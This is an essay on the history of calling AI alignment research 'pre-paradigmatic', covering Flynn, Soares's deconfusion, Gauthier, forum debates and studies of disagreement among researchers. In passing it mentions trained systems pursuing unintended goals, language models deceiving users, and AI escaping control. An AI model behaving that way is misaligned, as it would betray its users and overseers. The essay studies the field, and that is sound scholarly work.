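The earliest known use of "pre-paradigmatic" about the risks of advanced AI is in Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), though an older one may well exist in a forum thread. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. By AI strategy Flynn meant the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its politics and economics, so the essay is not mainly about the technical problem of alignment.

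Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for work in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, one whose central concepts, questions and methods nobody has properly defined. The entry *Disentanglement research* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates the essay to 27 September 2017 and repeats Flynn's example of someone good at such work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Ben Garfinkel supplied an example of a tangled question for the essay's notes. People planning for advanced AI want to know how it might arrive. AI could improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or a sudden breakthrough could make it better than humans at nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler each pictured this differently and found it difficult to explain their picture to the others. Terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do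 whatever people can) were too vague to help. A good list of scenarios would at least let people say that a policy would help in one scenario but not in another.

Flynn concluded that most work on concrete AI policy had to wait until someone had done this sorting. Some reviewers of a draft doubted that it was so central, and Flynn thought the disagreement was mainly about how many well-defined questions were already available. A commenter added that waiting had a downside, since governments would make AI policy anyway and would listen to whoever had turned up. The term "disentanglement research" still caught on. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide, says the field needs this kind of research because its key questions "have not been formalised".

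Flynn uses "preparadigmatic" to mean that a field's concepts are confused. His definition does not require rival schools, so it could fit a field with only one researcher.

### Deconfusion

Nate Soares (2018) recommends Flynn's essay in a footnote to MIRI's November 2018 research update, for more discussion of an idea that MIRI calls "deconfusion". This is the closest link in these years between MIRI's talk of confusion and the word "pre-paradigmatic", though Soares himself makes the diagnosis without using Kuhn's vocabulary.

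Soares defines deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about the subject clearly without having Georg Cantor's talent, because he had learned the coherent concepts that Cantor and others had worked out. One person's deconfusion can thus be passed on to many others. Soares thinks something similar happened to the discussion of AI risk. In 1998 even serious people argued without progress over remarks such as "we could just unplug it", and by 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

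In 2018, Soares was worried about confusion over words like "optimization" and "aiming". For example, nobody needs to fear that the chess program Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, apparently in part because these programs reason only about a board. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot mean having the correct physics, since ancient people reasoned about the world without it. It may mean having an internal model that somehow represents the whole of reality, but then one has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a model of a chessboard does not. Soares did not think these were the right questions either, and wrote that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment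 problem".

He argues that this work should come first because very powerful AI will have to be aimed at its tasks with great precision, which present concepts cannot support. Yet people can build such AI without better concepts, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Training a large system to pursue some target might also produce a system that pursues something else, as natural selection produced people who use contraception. He concludes that progress in AI will not supply the concepts as a by-product, so somebody has to look for them separately. The diamond problem of 2015 had already pointed to one such missing concept.

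The step about present concepts is the weakest, because Soares's main evidence is that he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if pressed to explain them. This shows that Soares was confused, but not that the field was. After Rob Bensinger linked to the update on the discussion site LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a commenter made a more specific point. People in machine learning use "optimization" for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, whereas MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. The commenter thought that the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself unnecessarily. Separating the two senses helps, but it doesn't solve Soares's problem, though it perhaps makes it easier to state as the question of when optimization in the first sense, during training, produces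 a system that optimizes in the second.

### Faraday, Maxwell and the Moon

Soares supported his case with two examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena using an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them, invented a mathematical language for electromagnetism and, in Soares's telling, reduced it all to three lines. Archimedes could do useful work in calculus some two thousand years before teachers could explain it to students. Soares thinks both fields could progress quickly only once someone had formalized the intuitions.

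These examples illustrate deconfusion well, but not a field without a paradigm. On Kuhn's dating, electricians had begun to take their foundations for granted by 1780, before Faraday was born. The other examples in Soares's notes also come from established fields. Lagrange and Hamilton reformulated mechanics, which had had a paradigm since Newton, and Cauchy made calculus more rigorous long after mathematicians had started using it with great success. A mature science can evidently still have badly confused concepts. Faraday's case also somewhat supports the experimenters, since he made a great deal of progress with ideas he could not formalise.

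Yudkowsky made the same point as Soares in a companion dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people try to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. More powerful engines would not help them much, because they could not work out where to point the rocket. Research into the motion of idealised bodies would look useless to anyone who wanted to see a rocket fly. Soares cited the dialogue to explain what MIRI's mathematics was for. Its results were meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, not to tell anyone how to build an aligned system.

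The analogy is better at explaining MIRI's position than at supporting it. Readers know what the rocket builders are missing because Newton discovered it. Nobody knows whether alignment has a comparably compact theory, or whether it is more like medicine, where doctors learned to prevent many diseases without one.

MIRI also planned experiments of its own. The update announced new work, much of it kept private, in which engineers would write software to test the researchers' intuitions. But Soares admitted that people would have to judge the results mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in them. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Soares and Salamon were describing a group whose neighbours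 did not share its standards for a good result, which is one of the features of Kuhn's early period.

But none of the twelve comments under Bensinger's post calls the field preparadigmatic. Commenters who use the word "paradigm" mean a way of building AI. One, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, worried about duplicating what MIRI had privately learned about "some new optimization paradigm".

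Dovetail, a research group that works on agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised agents), has since used the two vocabularies together. Its undated page *Pre-paradigmatic* traces the word to Kuhn and says that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining but have no common concepts or methods for explaining them. The page gives this as the reason many of the group's research problems take the form of deconfusion or a search for definitions.

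### Horses and cars

Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, also wrote about paradigms in 2018, after a workshop on AI safety organised by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of such research. Many people there worked on problems they could study in current systems, such as how to specify a reward, and hoped their solutions would still help with much more powerful AI. Gauthier saw a "paradigmatic gap" between current systems and the more powerful ones, which engineers might build so differently that the solutions, or even the problems, no longer mattered.

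The argument rests on a historical analogy. In the 1890s New York had over a hundred thousand working horses. Their dung blew about as dust in dry weather, flooded the streets in wet weather, and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it, because a growing city seemed to need horses. Then cars and electric trolleys replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared. Cars brought new problems, such as exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the horse era could have planned for. Some old problems remained, such as people being run over, but traffic lights and airbags look nothing like the remedies used for horses.

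Gauthier then listed features of machine learning that might be replaced, as the horse was. These included gradient descent (adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error), the separation of training from use, and reinforcement learning. Gauthier expected most of them to be obsolete within decades, but admitted that this was only an intuition.

In a footnote, Gauthier says the essay is not about Kuhnian paradigm shifts. Kuhn made the strong claim that theories on either side of a scientific revolution cannot be measured by a common standard. Gauthier meant something much simpler, the tools and procedures that engineers use to reach their targets.

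Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on how to specify objectives for AI systems, discussed the list in a session at a conference in London the same year. They rated each assumption from 1 to 10, once for how much safety work relied on it and once for how likely it was to hold for general AI. They relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit that framework. Most of the other assumptions seemed either likely to last or easy to do without. Designing good objectives, for instance, did not depend on how a network learned. Leike also drew the opposite lesson from the analogy, that someone in the horse era could have imagined extremely fast horses and come up with roads closed to pedestrians. The same person might have worried needlessly about the effects of high speed on the human body, but Krakovna thought planning ahead was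 worth a few false alarms.

They strongly expected all but one of the assumptions they relied on heavily to last. The exception was that an agent chooses from a list of separate actions rather than varying its behaviour continuously. Krakovna was unsure how much this mattered, since researchers would probably find good ways to divide continuous behaviour into separate actions. The assumption has held up well in language models, which choose one word or piece of a word at a time from a fixed list. Gradient descent and the split between training and use have also lasted. Eight years is too short to refute a forecast about decades, but so far nothing has replaced these features of machine learning.

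An audience member in London added another assumption, that an agent is separate from its environment. MIRI was already studying agents without making that assumption. This suggests an answer to Gauthier, that the more abstractly researchers state a problem, the more likely it is to stay relevant after the technology changes. Gauthier accepted this for the most philosophical parts of the field but doubted that it applied to work on current systems.

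### Two worries under one word

Soares and Gauthier could both be right, but they had nearly opposite worries. Gauthier feared that advanced AI would be so unlike the systems of 2018 that research on those systems would be wasted. Soares feared that it would be too much like them, because he thought an AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. MIRI was looking for new foundations to replace gradient descent, so in Gauthier's terms it hoped to bring about a change of paradigm.

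A field can agree on what counts as a good result while its technology keeps changing, or share a technology without agreeing on what counts as a good result. Microprocessor engineers, one of Burfoot's examples of researchers with a paradigm, kept replacing their lasers, chemicals and designs, but for decades they agreed that a good result was a faster or cheaper chip. Alignment researchers could all study the same type of neural network for thirty years and still disagree about what would count as having aligned one. The remedies also differ. Gauthier wanted researchers to consider spreading their efforts across possible technologies, which would not help a field whose members disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

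Later writers have not always kept these apart. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, whose timeline of AI systems runs to 2022, says that the field's pioneers started before deep learning took off and that this explains some of its paradigms. It then immediately calls the field pre-paradigmatic, using a dictionary definition that describes a science without consensus. A newcomer could easily conclude that the field is immature because the technology changed.

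The vocabulary changed on the AI Alignment Forum, where much of this discussion takes place. The EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site's official launch to 29 October 2018. In their announcement, the founders hoped to help the field form good standards and methodologies, but did not use the word "pre-paradigmatic". Their rewritten introduction, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), keeps that hope and adds that better communication would help "the pre-paradigmatic field". It also recommends four introductory series to newcomers because they cover several different paradigms within the field. The two statements are compatible under Kuhn's later view that rival schools each have their own paradigm, but the page does not explain this.

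## How the description spread in forum writing, 2019 to 2023

None of the twelve comments under Bensinger's post in November 2018 called alignment preparadigmatic. On 30 April 2023, the LessWrong user shminux (2023) began *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities of extinction…?* by saying that people in local alignment circles generally accept the description. shminux gives no argument for it and goes straight on to ask what follows from it.

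Nobody seems to have counted how often forum writers used the word "preparadigmatic" from 2019 to 2023. The evidence consists of dated documents, mostly posts and comments, from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. These can show that a writer expected readers to know the description by a certain date, but not what share of researchers agreed with it, because people who found the word useless had little reason to mention it.

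### Scott Alexander's review of Kuhn

An obvious candidate for the source of the description is Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 8 January 2019, which introduced many people in these circles to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Alexander compares a field without a paradigm to scientists' caricature of philosophy. Aristotelians may all agree that one of them has found a good new way to think about bioethics, but a utilitarian will ask what a telos (an inherent purpose) is and why anyone would think an embryo has one. Alexander says debates between schools have to go back to first principles, "in a way that never works".

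The review does not mention AI alignment, and it ends by suggesting that Kuhn had anticipated predictive coding, a theory that the brain perceives by combining its expectations with evidence from the senses. Some readers of the copy on LessWrong connected the review to alignment themselves. One found Kuhn's picture of science so messy that they became less confident that people would get advanced AI right the first time. Another, writing when LessWrong users reviewed the site's posts from 2019, called alignment preparadigmatic and said the Kuhn review had helped. But this reader credited much of their thinking about paradigms to talks by Geoff Anders at a retreat run by an organisation called Paradigm.

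Flynn was already using the term this way in 2017, before Alexander's review, and no known document traces the description of alignment back to the review. The review probably helped the description spread a little by giving people who had not read Kuhn a vivid idea of what a field without a paradigm is like.

If so, they learned a version of Kuhn with very little about exemplars, the solved problems that others in a field can copy. Alexander describes a real science as one where everyone agrees on a single paradigm, and paradigms as "whole ways of looking at the world", which is close to what Kuhn later called the disciplinary matrix. Someone who knew Kuhn only from this review would probably take "preparadigmatic" to mean that people disagree and talk past one another, and might not think to ask whether the field had an exemplar.

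Alexander also had trouble applying the concept outside physics and chemistry. He could not say which paradigms three papers he had recently discussed belonged to. The papers covered the effects of antidepressants, the rate at which species are going extinct, and gender bias in open-source software. Biological psychiatry seemed to be the paradigm of the first, but a doctor a thousand years ago could have run the same comparison on different kinds of leeches. The paradigm might instead be evidence-based medicine, but then it has nothing to do with the content of the research. Alignment research raises the same difficulty. A team that measures how often a language model deceives its users can rely on the ordinary methods of machine learning, and whether that counts as working within a paradigm depends on how broadly one uses the word.

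One commenter on the review recommended starting with Kuhn's 1969 postscript, where he accepts that the early schools had paradigms of their own. Another commenter posted a copy of the postscript.

### A comment about grants

The earliest known document that takes for granted that alignment is preparadigmatic is a comment on the EA Forum from the second half of 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a grant fund in the effective altruism movement, had announced thirteen grants in August, several of them to people working independently on AI safety. The fund's managers already used MIRI's vocabulary. They gave $20,000 to Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student who wanted to do "independent deconfusion research".

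A reader asked why so few of the independent safety researchers in the last two rounds had any visible presence online. The reader would have started with people who left interesting comments on LessWrong, and named five. One of the five replied, and was sceptical of people who did private research and never wrote it up, unless they had already produced good work on alignment. The commenter gave some weight to good technical work in another field, but thought "the pre-paradigmatic nature of Alignment research" made it a weaker guide because "the tails come apart". This means that the people who are best at one thing are often not the best at another, even when the two abilities usually go together.

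The commenter made this point in parentheses, without explaining the word or defending the description, and evidently expected other readers of a thread about grants to understand it. We can't tell from one comment how many did. But the same commenter estimated that the whole research community had fewer than a hundred people, and a few frequent writers could quickly make a word familiar in a group that small.

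The comment also contains an early practical inference, that skill with the settled methods of one field is weak evidence of skill in a field that has none. This is plausible, since a mathematician with a strong record has mostly shown that they can solve well-posed problems, while someone in a preparadigmatic field has to work out what the problems are. Yet Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote nearly the opposite in explaining one of the same grants. He considered success in mathematical olympiads, where the problems are extremely well posed, one of the best predictors of progress on the core issues in AI safety. Neither writer offered data. They could both be partly right if raw ability matters a lot and a publication record in another field adds little to it.

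### What people were saying in private

In March 2021 Adam Shimi, who studied how alignment researchers produce knowledge, posted a framework on the Alignment Forum for sorting their work. Shimi first described opening a new post there and having to guess from the author's name what kind of research it was. Readers don't have to guess this way in complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Anyone trained in the subject can see that a paper proves, for example, a lower bound, and knows how lower bounds fit into the larger project. Shimi concluded that complexity theory has a paradigm and alignment does not, but argued against alignment adopting a single paradigm.

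Shimi wrote that several people wanted to make alignment paradigmatic, and a reader asked for names or links. Shimi gave neither, because the subject had come up only in personal calls and chats, and it seemed wrong to name people who had been speaking privately.

Another reader wrote that lots of people called alignment preparadigmatic and said this made it confusing and hard to navigate, but that none of them seemed to be pushing for a paradigm soon. The reader suspected that Shimi had mistaken complaints about the state of the field for a plan to change it.

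The exchange is the best evidence of how common the description was by early 2021. It also suggests that people used the description more in conversation than in published posts, so a search of the forums would date its spread too late. And it shows that people could agree on the description without agreeing on what to do, though even Shimi had not found it easy to separate the two. The reader who wanted names observed that the post was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic. Shimi largely agreed, and said that an earlier draft had argued for doing so.

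This reader thought the question "paradigmatic or not?" was too simple. In their view, research forms clusters, some better organised than others, and people draw a field's boundaries partly around them. Small paradigms can also sit inside larger ones. The reader counted Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's work and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work among the attempts to start a paradigm that everybody might eventually follow. This view is much closer to Kuhn's later position, in which a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, than to the usual claim that alignment as a whole has no paradigm.

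### Guides for newcomers

People new to the field increasingly met the description in texts meant to help them. The Alignment Forum's introduction used it in 2021, and so did John Wentworth's guide to becoming an independent alignment researcher. In 2022 Cameron Berg published a sequence of posts on building a paradigm for the safety of advanced AI. Berg organized the work as a series of questions, starting with what kind of system advanced AI would be and how it might go wrong, then turning to how to control it. Berg could assume readers already agreed that the field lacked a paradigm. Kuhn's account of how a first paradigm wins acceptance, however, gives reason to doubt that anyone can design one in advance.

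In *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, from the same year, Chin writes that AI safety "is a pre-paradigmatic field". Researchers have no universally accepted description of the alignment problem, Chin explains, so the field is organised around individual researchers and institutions with their own formulations. Chin mentions that some people prefer "non-paradigmatic", because the nature of the problem may never be settled and the field may therefore never converge. The variety could be an advantage if different groups make progress on different ways in which AI might fail.

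Part of the description's route into this guide is known. Chin wrote the guide while taking part in Refine, a programme Shimi had set up to help new researchers develop their own agendas, and modelled the guide's division of research into conceptual, theoretical and applied work on Shimi's. Shimi had called the field preparadigmatic in 2021. In 2022 he was training newcomers, one of whom wrote an introduction for the next group. In a small community, this may be enough to turn a remark into common knowledge.

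Chin also lists what the guide calls the field's current paradigms. The oldest concerns "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than people and improves by rewriting its own code. Another concerns "prosaic AI", built by continuing with today's methods, and a third concerns AI that resembles the brain. These are mostly expectations about how advanced AI will arise, and researchers who share one may still disagree about which results are good. Chin also writes that nearly everyone in the field accepts a few core arguments: AI could become far more powerful than it is, this could go badly, and people can do something about it now. Researchers can accept all of these without agreeing on how to do the work.

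A reader thanked Chin for the guide and described trying to place their own research within AI safety, "but as you point out this is still too early". The reader accepted that the field had no settled shape but questioned the guide's map of it, asking which peer-reviewed papers lay behind it, why seed AI was so important and why brain-like AI was included at all. Chin answered that most of the writing on seed AI came from MIRI before deep learning took off, and conceded that brain-like AI had attracted little work so far. The claim that a field has no agreed structure is easier to accept than any particular account of its structure, and a newcomer has almost no way to check that claim.

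Later in 2022 a writer on the EA Forum reported often seeing the phrase "AI Alignment is pre-paradigmatic", and noticed that the prefix seems to imply that a paradigm will eventually arrive. The writer doubted that this would happen by itself. Physicists dropped classical mechanics at small scales after experiments contradicted it, but nobody can run the decisive experiments on AI systems that do not exist yet. The writer therefore wanted researchers to deliberately expose the assumptions behind each other's agendas. The writer used Kuhn's vocabulary but rejected his view that fields mature mainly by waiting.

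The meaning of "preparadigmatic" was also changing. In another exchange on the EA Forum, one user called interpretability and the study of biased datasets "paradigmatic", and MIRI's agent foundations and Christiano's proposals "pre-paradigmatic". Another user replied that the first group simply had the support of the machine-learning profession, and that the second might be just as paradigmatic, in Kuhn's sense, within effective altruism and the circle around LessWrong.

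In this exchange "pre-paradigmatic" has gone from describing a whole field to labelling abstract or speculative projects, and it can apply to a single grant proposal. This makes it easy to move from saying that alignment lacks a paradigm to saying that the field needs MIRI's kind of research, although Kuhn's early electricians, who also lacked a paradigm, spent much of their time on experiments. Dovetail later wrote in its glossary that alignment "is often described as pre-paradigmatic" without naming anyone who had described it that way.

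### Can anyone be confident about extinction?

In the 2023 post, shminux uses the description in a new way, to argue for less confident forecasts. According to shminux, some people are almost sure that AI will kill everyone, reasoning roughly that there are many ways to die, only one chance to get it right and no step-by-step instructions. Others are almost sure that AI will turn out like earlier disruptive inventions, which have done more good than harm. Shminux could follow both arguments but didn't understand how people could be so sure of something that has neither empirical confirmation nor sound science behind it. In the comments, shminux added that the field was full of unknown unknowns and had recently had giant surprises in both directions, so probabilities of extinction between 10% and 90% seemed reasonable, but not anything more extreme.

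One commenter answered that people can be confident about an outcome without knowing the details, and gave the example of an airliner that has lost all its controls except the throttle. The pilots have no good theory of how to steer with the throttle, so they cannot say how long the flight will last or where it will end. But they can be sure that the aircraft will come down, and that only a small fraction of the ways it could come down are good. Another commenter asked how anyone knew that humanity was in such an aircraft rather than on a ship, which bobs about harmlessly when nobody can steer it.

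The main disagreement, which the two analogies illustrate, is about what happens by default when nobody knows how to align a powerful system. The lack of a working theory of alignment is a reason to expect disaster if disaster is the default, but it hardly matters if the default is harmless. Calling the field "preparadigmatic" does not help to decide which default is correct.

Another commenter tried to derive the pessimistic default from uncertainty alone. The commenter argued that a person who knows nothing about the future should expect the solar system's atoms to end up in a random arrangement, and that almost all arrangements contain nothing humans value, but admitted that this was an oversimplification. A reply pointed out that even a vast number of bad outcomes can have a low total probability if each is improbable enough. Most ways of piling up bricks don't make a house, but builders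 who set out to make one usually succeed. The argument works only if nobody is steering towards a good outcome, or nobody can, which is the point in dispute.

Another commenter objected that 10% and 90% are not very far apart. This is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Evidence multiplies the odds by its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

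| Change in probability | Change in odds | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 1:9 to 9:1 | 81 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 1:9,999 to 1:99 | 101 |
| 90% to 99.9% | 9:1 to 999:1 | 111 |

The commenter was right that it takes more evidence to get from 0.01% to 1% than from 10% to 90%, though only slightly more. The second step is also large. To justify its factor of 81, a forecaster would need six or seven independent findings, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The last row of the table supports shminux, because getting from 90% to 99.9% takes still more evidence.

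A further reply recommended looking at the structure of the arguments. Someone who knows nothing about a claim can start at 50%. If many separate routes lead to catastrophe, and avoiding it requires many things to go right together, the probability soon rises. Seven independent routes with a 10% chance each give 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But a catastrophe can also be described as a chain of seven steps that must all happen. If each step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the result is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Forecasters choose which description to use, and without an accepted theory they have little basis for judging which routes are independent or whether they have listed them all. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a field's immaturity should limit confidence, although shminux did not put it this way.

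Another commenter in the discussion argued that GPT-4 was poor at mathematics and strategy, that its successor would improve less, and that language models would therefore not threaten human survival. That forecast has since failed, as language models have become extremely good at mathematics. The mistake fits shminux's warning about surprises, but it concerned what AI would be able to do. It does not show that someone is wrong to be confident about what would happen if very capable AI arrived and nobody could control it.

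Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the arguments for a high risk might be almost entirely separate from the science of alignment. If they are, a machine-learning engineer could think poorly of alignment research and still have good reason to want the problem solved. Similarly, eighteenth-century electricians could be certain that a charged Leyden jar would give a shock long before they agreed on what electricity was. The conclusion about modest forecasts therefore holds only for people whose confidence depends on the field's own concepts. Soares, who in 2018 was confused about how to name the alignment problem, later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two are consistent if his confidence rests on something like the airliner argument, but then the quality of that argument matters more than whether the field has a paradigm.

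The practical difference may also be smaller than the post's title suggests. The commenter who had argued from random atoms put the risk at "90%+" and left about 10% for the chance of being wrong about everything, which is close to the limit shminux would accept. Another commenter preferred conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if AI companies continue as they are, because people deciding on a policy need to compare what happens with and without it.

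### A word without a shared model

In 2023 two people who worked on LessWrong published a conversation about paradigms and intellectual progress. One said that people called alignment preparadigmatic without seeming to share a precise idea of what the word meant, and that most of them did not appear to have read Kuhn. This was only an impression, but the documents are consistent with it. The 2019 commenter used the word to explain why talent might not carry over from other fields, and the 2021 reader had heard it from people who found the field hard to navigate. Chin used it to mean that researchers had not agreed on the problem, and shminux used it to mean that forecasts had no sound science behind them.

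The same participant had once thought alignment should aim to become paradigmatic, but now thought it seemed better to aim for a field that can form a paradigm, notice when it stops working and form another. The second participant asked whether this would happen anyway, since flaws in a first paradigm usually lead people to the next. The first replied that it might, but that people who already have a paradigm may also cling to it, and that there might be little time in alignment to waste on a bad one. They agreed that nobody could do much to choose a good paradigm from the top down.

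The first participant then proposed to improve how researchers judge one another. Nobody has built an aligned superintelligence, so alignment researchers cannot judge one another by that kind of success. They rely on the opinions of people they already consider good. The participant compared this to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. In the simplest version, each person divides their score among the people they endorse, and the ranking is a set of scores that this process leaves unchanged.

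Such a method has trouble with a field of rival schools. Suppose that six researchers belong to one school and three to another, and that everyone endorses only members of their own school. Scores then never pass between the schools, so any division of the total between them is as stable as any other. PageRank avoids this by also giving every page a small equal share of the total. With that rule, the larger school gets exactly two thirds of the total and the smaller gets one third, whichever is doing better work. Agreement across schools has to come from results that impress people in both, and a better way of adding up opinions cannot replace those results.

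The second participant had a related worry that an explicit score gives people something to game and encourages them to follow the crowd when they would otherwise have to make up their own minds. The first replied that researchers who work together always rely on each other's judgements to learn about reality, so the choice is between better and worse ways of judging.

A commenter under the conversation suggested testing whether such judgements are reliable by taking the older results that alignment researchers now most often count as progress and checking how highly colleagues rated those results when they first appeared. Esteem would probably have to be measured by citations and forum votes, which both partly reflect popularity. Even so, the test would be a search for evidence of progress that all the rival schools recognise, which Kuhn thought very hard to find in a field's early period.

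## The evidence from disagreement among researchers

Many of the writers who called alignment preparadigmatic offered no evidence for it. Eleni Angelou, who works in the philosophy of science, tried to supply some in a seminar paper from about 2022 that compares the field with Kuhn's account. Later studies have measured parts of what Angelou described, and together they allow a rough test of whether alignment has the four features of Kuhn's preparadigmatic period: rival schools, a constant return to foundations, no agreed set of problems and no agreed standard for a good result.

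### Three directions and two communities

Angelou counted three main directions in alignment research. In assistance games, which Stuart Russell proposed, a machine has to learn what a person wants while helping them. Researchers in agent foundations look for concepts that the field seems to lack. Paul Christiano proposes "prosaic" ways to align systems built with today's methods, such as getting a model to report what it knows.

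These research directions resemble the schools of early electricity in that each starts from a different idea of what goes wrong. Supporters of assistance games worry about a machine that is too sure of a badly stated goal, agent-foundations researchers about concepts nobody has defined, and Christiano about systems whose work people can't check. A success in one direction would not obviously count as a success in the others. But Angelou also wrote that without a paradigm all proposals seem equally promising, which differs slightly from Kuhn's claim that all *facts* seem equally relevant. The early electricians favored their own theories, and alignment researchers usually do too.

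Angelou's other evidence was institutional. In 2022 the field had an estimated 400 people, no journal of its own and hardly any university courses. But alignment probably falls under Kuhn's exception for fields that exist to meet an outside need, and the evidence is also dated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 2,874 papers purely on AI safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, so a field can evidently acquire a large literature without first settling its foundations.

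Roytburg and Miller looked for a different division, between AI safety researchers, who worry about systems escaping control, and AI ethics researchers, who worry about bias and injustice in systems already in use. Both groups use the word "alignment" but disagree about what it means. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Random pairing would have given roughly half, because the groups are similar in size. The separation is therefore real, though 51% of these authors had work that matched the keywords of both groups.

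Separate research groups are rival schools in Kuhn's sense only if they offer competing accounts of the same thing, as early researchers of electricity did. Someone who studies bias in hiring software and someone who studies deception by advanced AI systems may simply have different jobs. But they seem to offer competing accounts when they argue about what an aligned system would be.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

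Angelou thought most alignment researchers were fundamentally confused about their field, and cited John Wentworth, whose research plan began with sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency". Wentworth's plan is good evidence of confusion in his part of the field, but little evidence of confusion among people who train language models to refuse dangerous requests, since they can do their work without a theory of agency.

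In early 2023, Nate Soares made the broader claim that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a team of skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that each talented newcomer with their own vision started in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's did not speed each other up, adding Wentworth's helped neither, and Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy were each pursuing yet another approach. He thought assistants and good support might make one of these people about twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get capable leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

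He thought this was healthy, and normal for a field being built, but also worrying. In his deliberately crude model, every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so recruiting more leaders would never produce a solution sooner.

One commenter replaced the fixed period with a random one that averages 30 years and has the same chance of ending in each year it lasts. The first of n researchers then succeeds after 30/n years on average, so ten researchers need three years, the same as if they had divided the work perfectly. Another commenter noted that Soares's point survives if every approach needs some minimum time. If 20 of the 30 years are unavoidable, ten researchers need 20 + 10/10 = 21 years on average. The disagreement is about how much of the work has to happen in sequence, and nobody in the discussion had a measurement of that.

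The observation has two weaknesses as evidence of a missing paradigm. First, Soares chose people known for having their own agendas, and such people will look independent in any field. His examples of visionaries who wandered off alone include Laplace, Hamilton and Einstein, who all worked in an established science. Second, no field meets the standard that four times as many people should finish the work in a quarter of the time. As one commenter complained, managers of large projects know that adding people can even slow the work down.

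One commenter also replied with two counterexamples: mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Several groups were working in these areas, and both had grown a lot in two years. The commenter thought they were less preparadigmatic than the agendas Soares had in mind. The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly argues, in an undated manuscript, that some strands of empirical alignment research are unified enough for philosophers of science to study.

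In another reply, a commenter blamed the culture of the forums. The commenter argued that academics have to build on the literature because reviewers will reject a paper that reinvents an existing idea, while on LessWrong it is more fun to formalise something oneself, and doing so earns more approval. This commenter thought the field would have understood agency years sooner if people had started from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. If the commenter is right, changing the incentives would get researchers to build on each other's work, without any new theory.

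### What counts as the problem

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They start from a simple definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most researchers would probably accept this. But many of them speak as if the field were about catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal even though it also aims to reduce harm.

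To describe this, Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which actually governs how they use the word. A survey that asked only for definitions could therefore miss the disagreement, because researchers could give similar definitions and still sort actual projects differently.

Their finding is about the borders of "AI safety", a wider field than alignment. Researchers can share theories and methods while disputing who else belongs to the field. The dispute is also partly ethical, because people who rank harms differently will want the field to study different things. A better theory of neural networks would not settle that disagreement.

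There is a similar dispute about alignment proper. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026) tries to list the work that aims directly at aligning AI far more capable than people, and acknowledges that many projects' place on the list is debatable. In a reply to the post, one researcher agreed that more people should work on methods that keep working however capable AI becomes, but thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the incremental progress most people pursue doesn't help. Both sides agree on the goal and can name the same projects, but they disagree about whether solving today's problems is part of solving the later problem. A list of problems that satisfied one side would therefore look incomplete or irrelevant to the other.

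This is milder than the condition of Kuhn's early natural historians. Even Dovetail, which calls the field preparadigmatic, recognises a common cluster of problems. Alignment seems to have the third feature only in part.

### What seventeen experts told an interviewer

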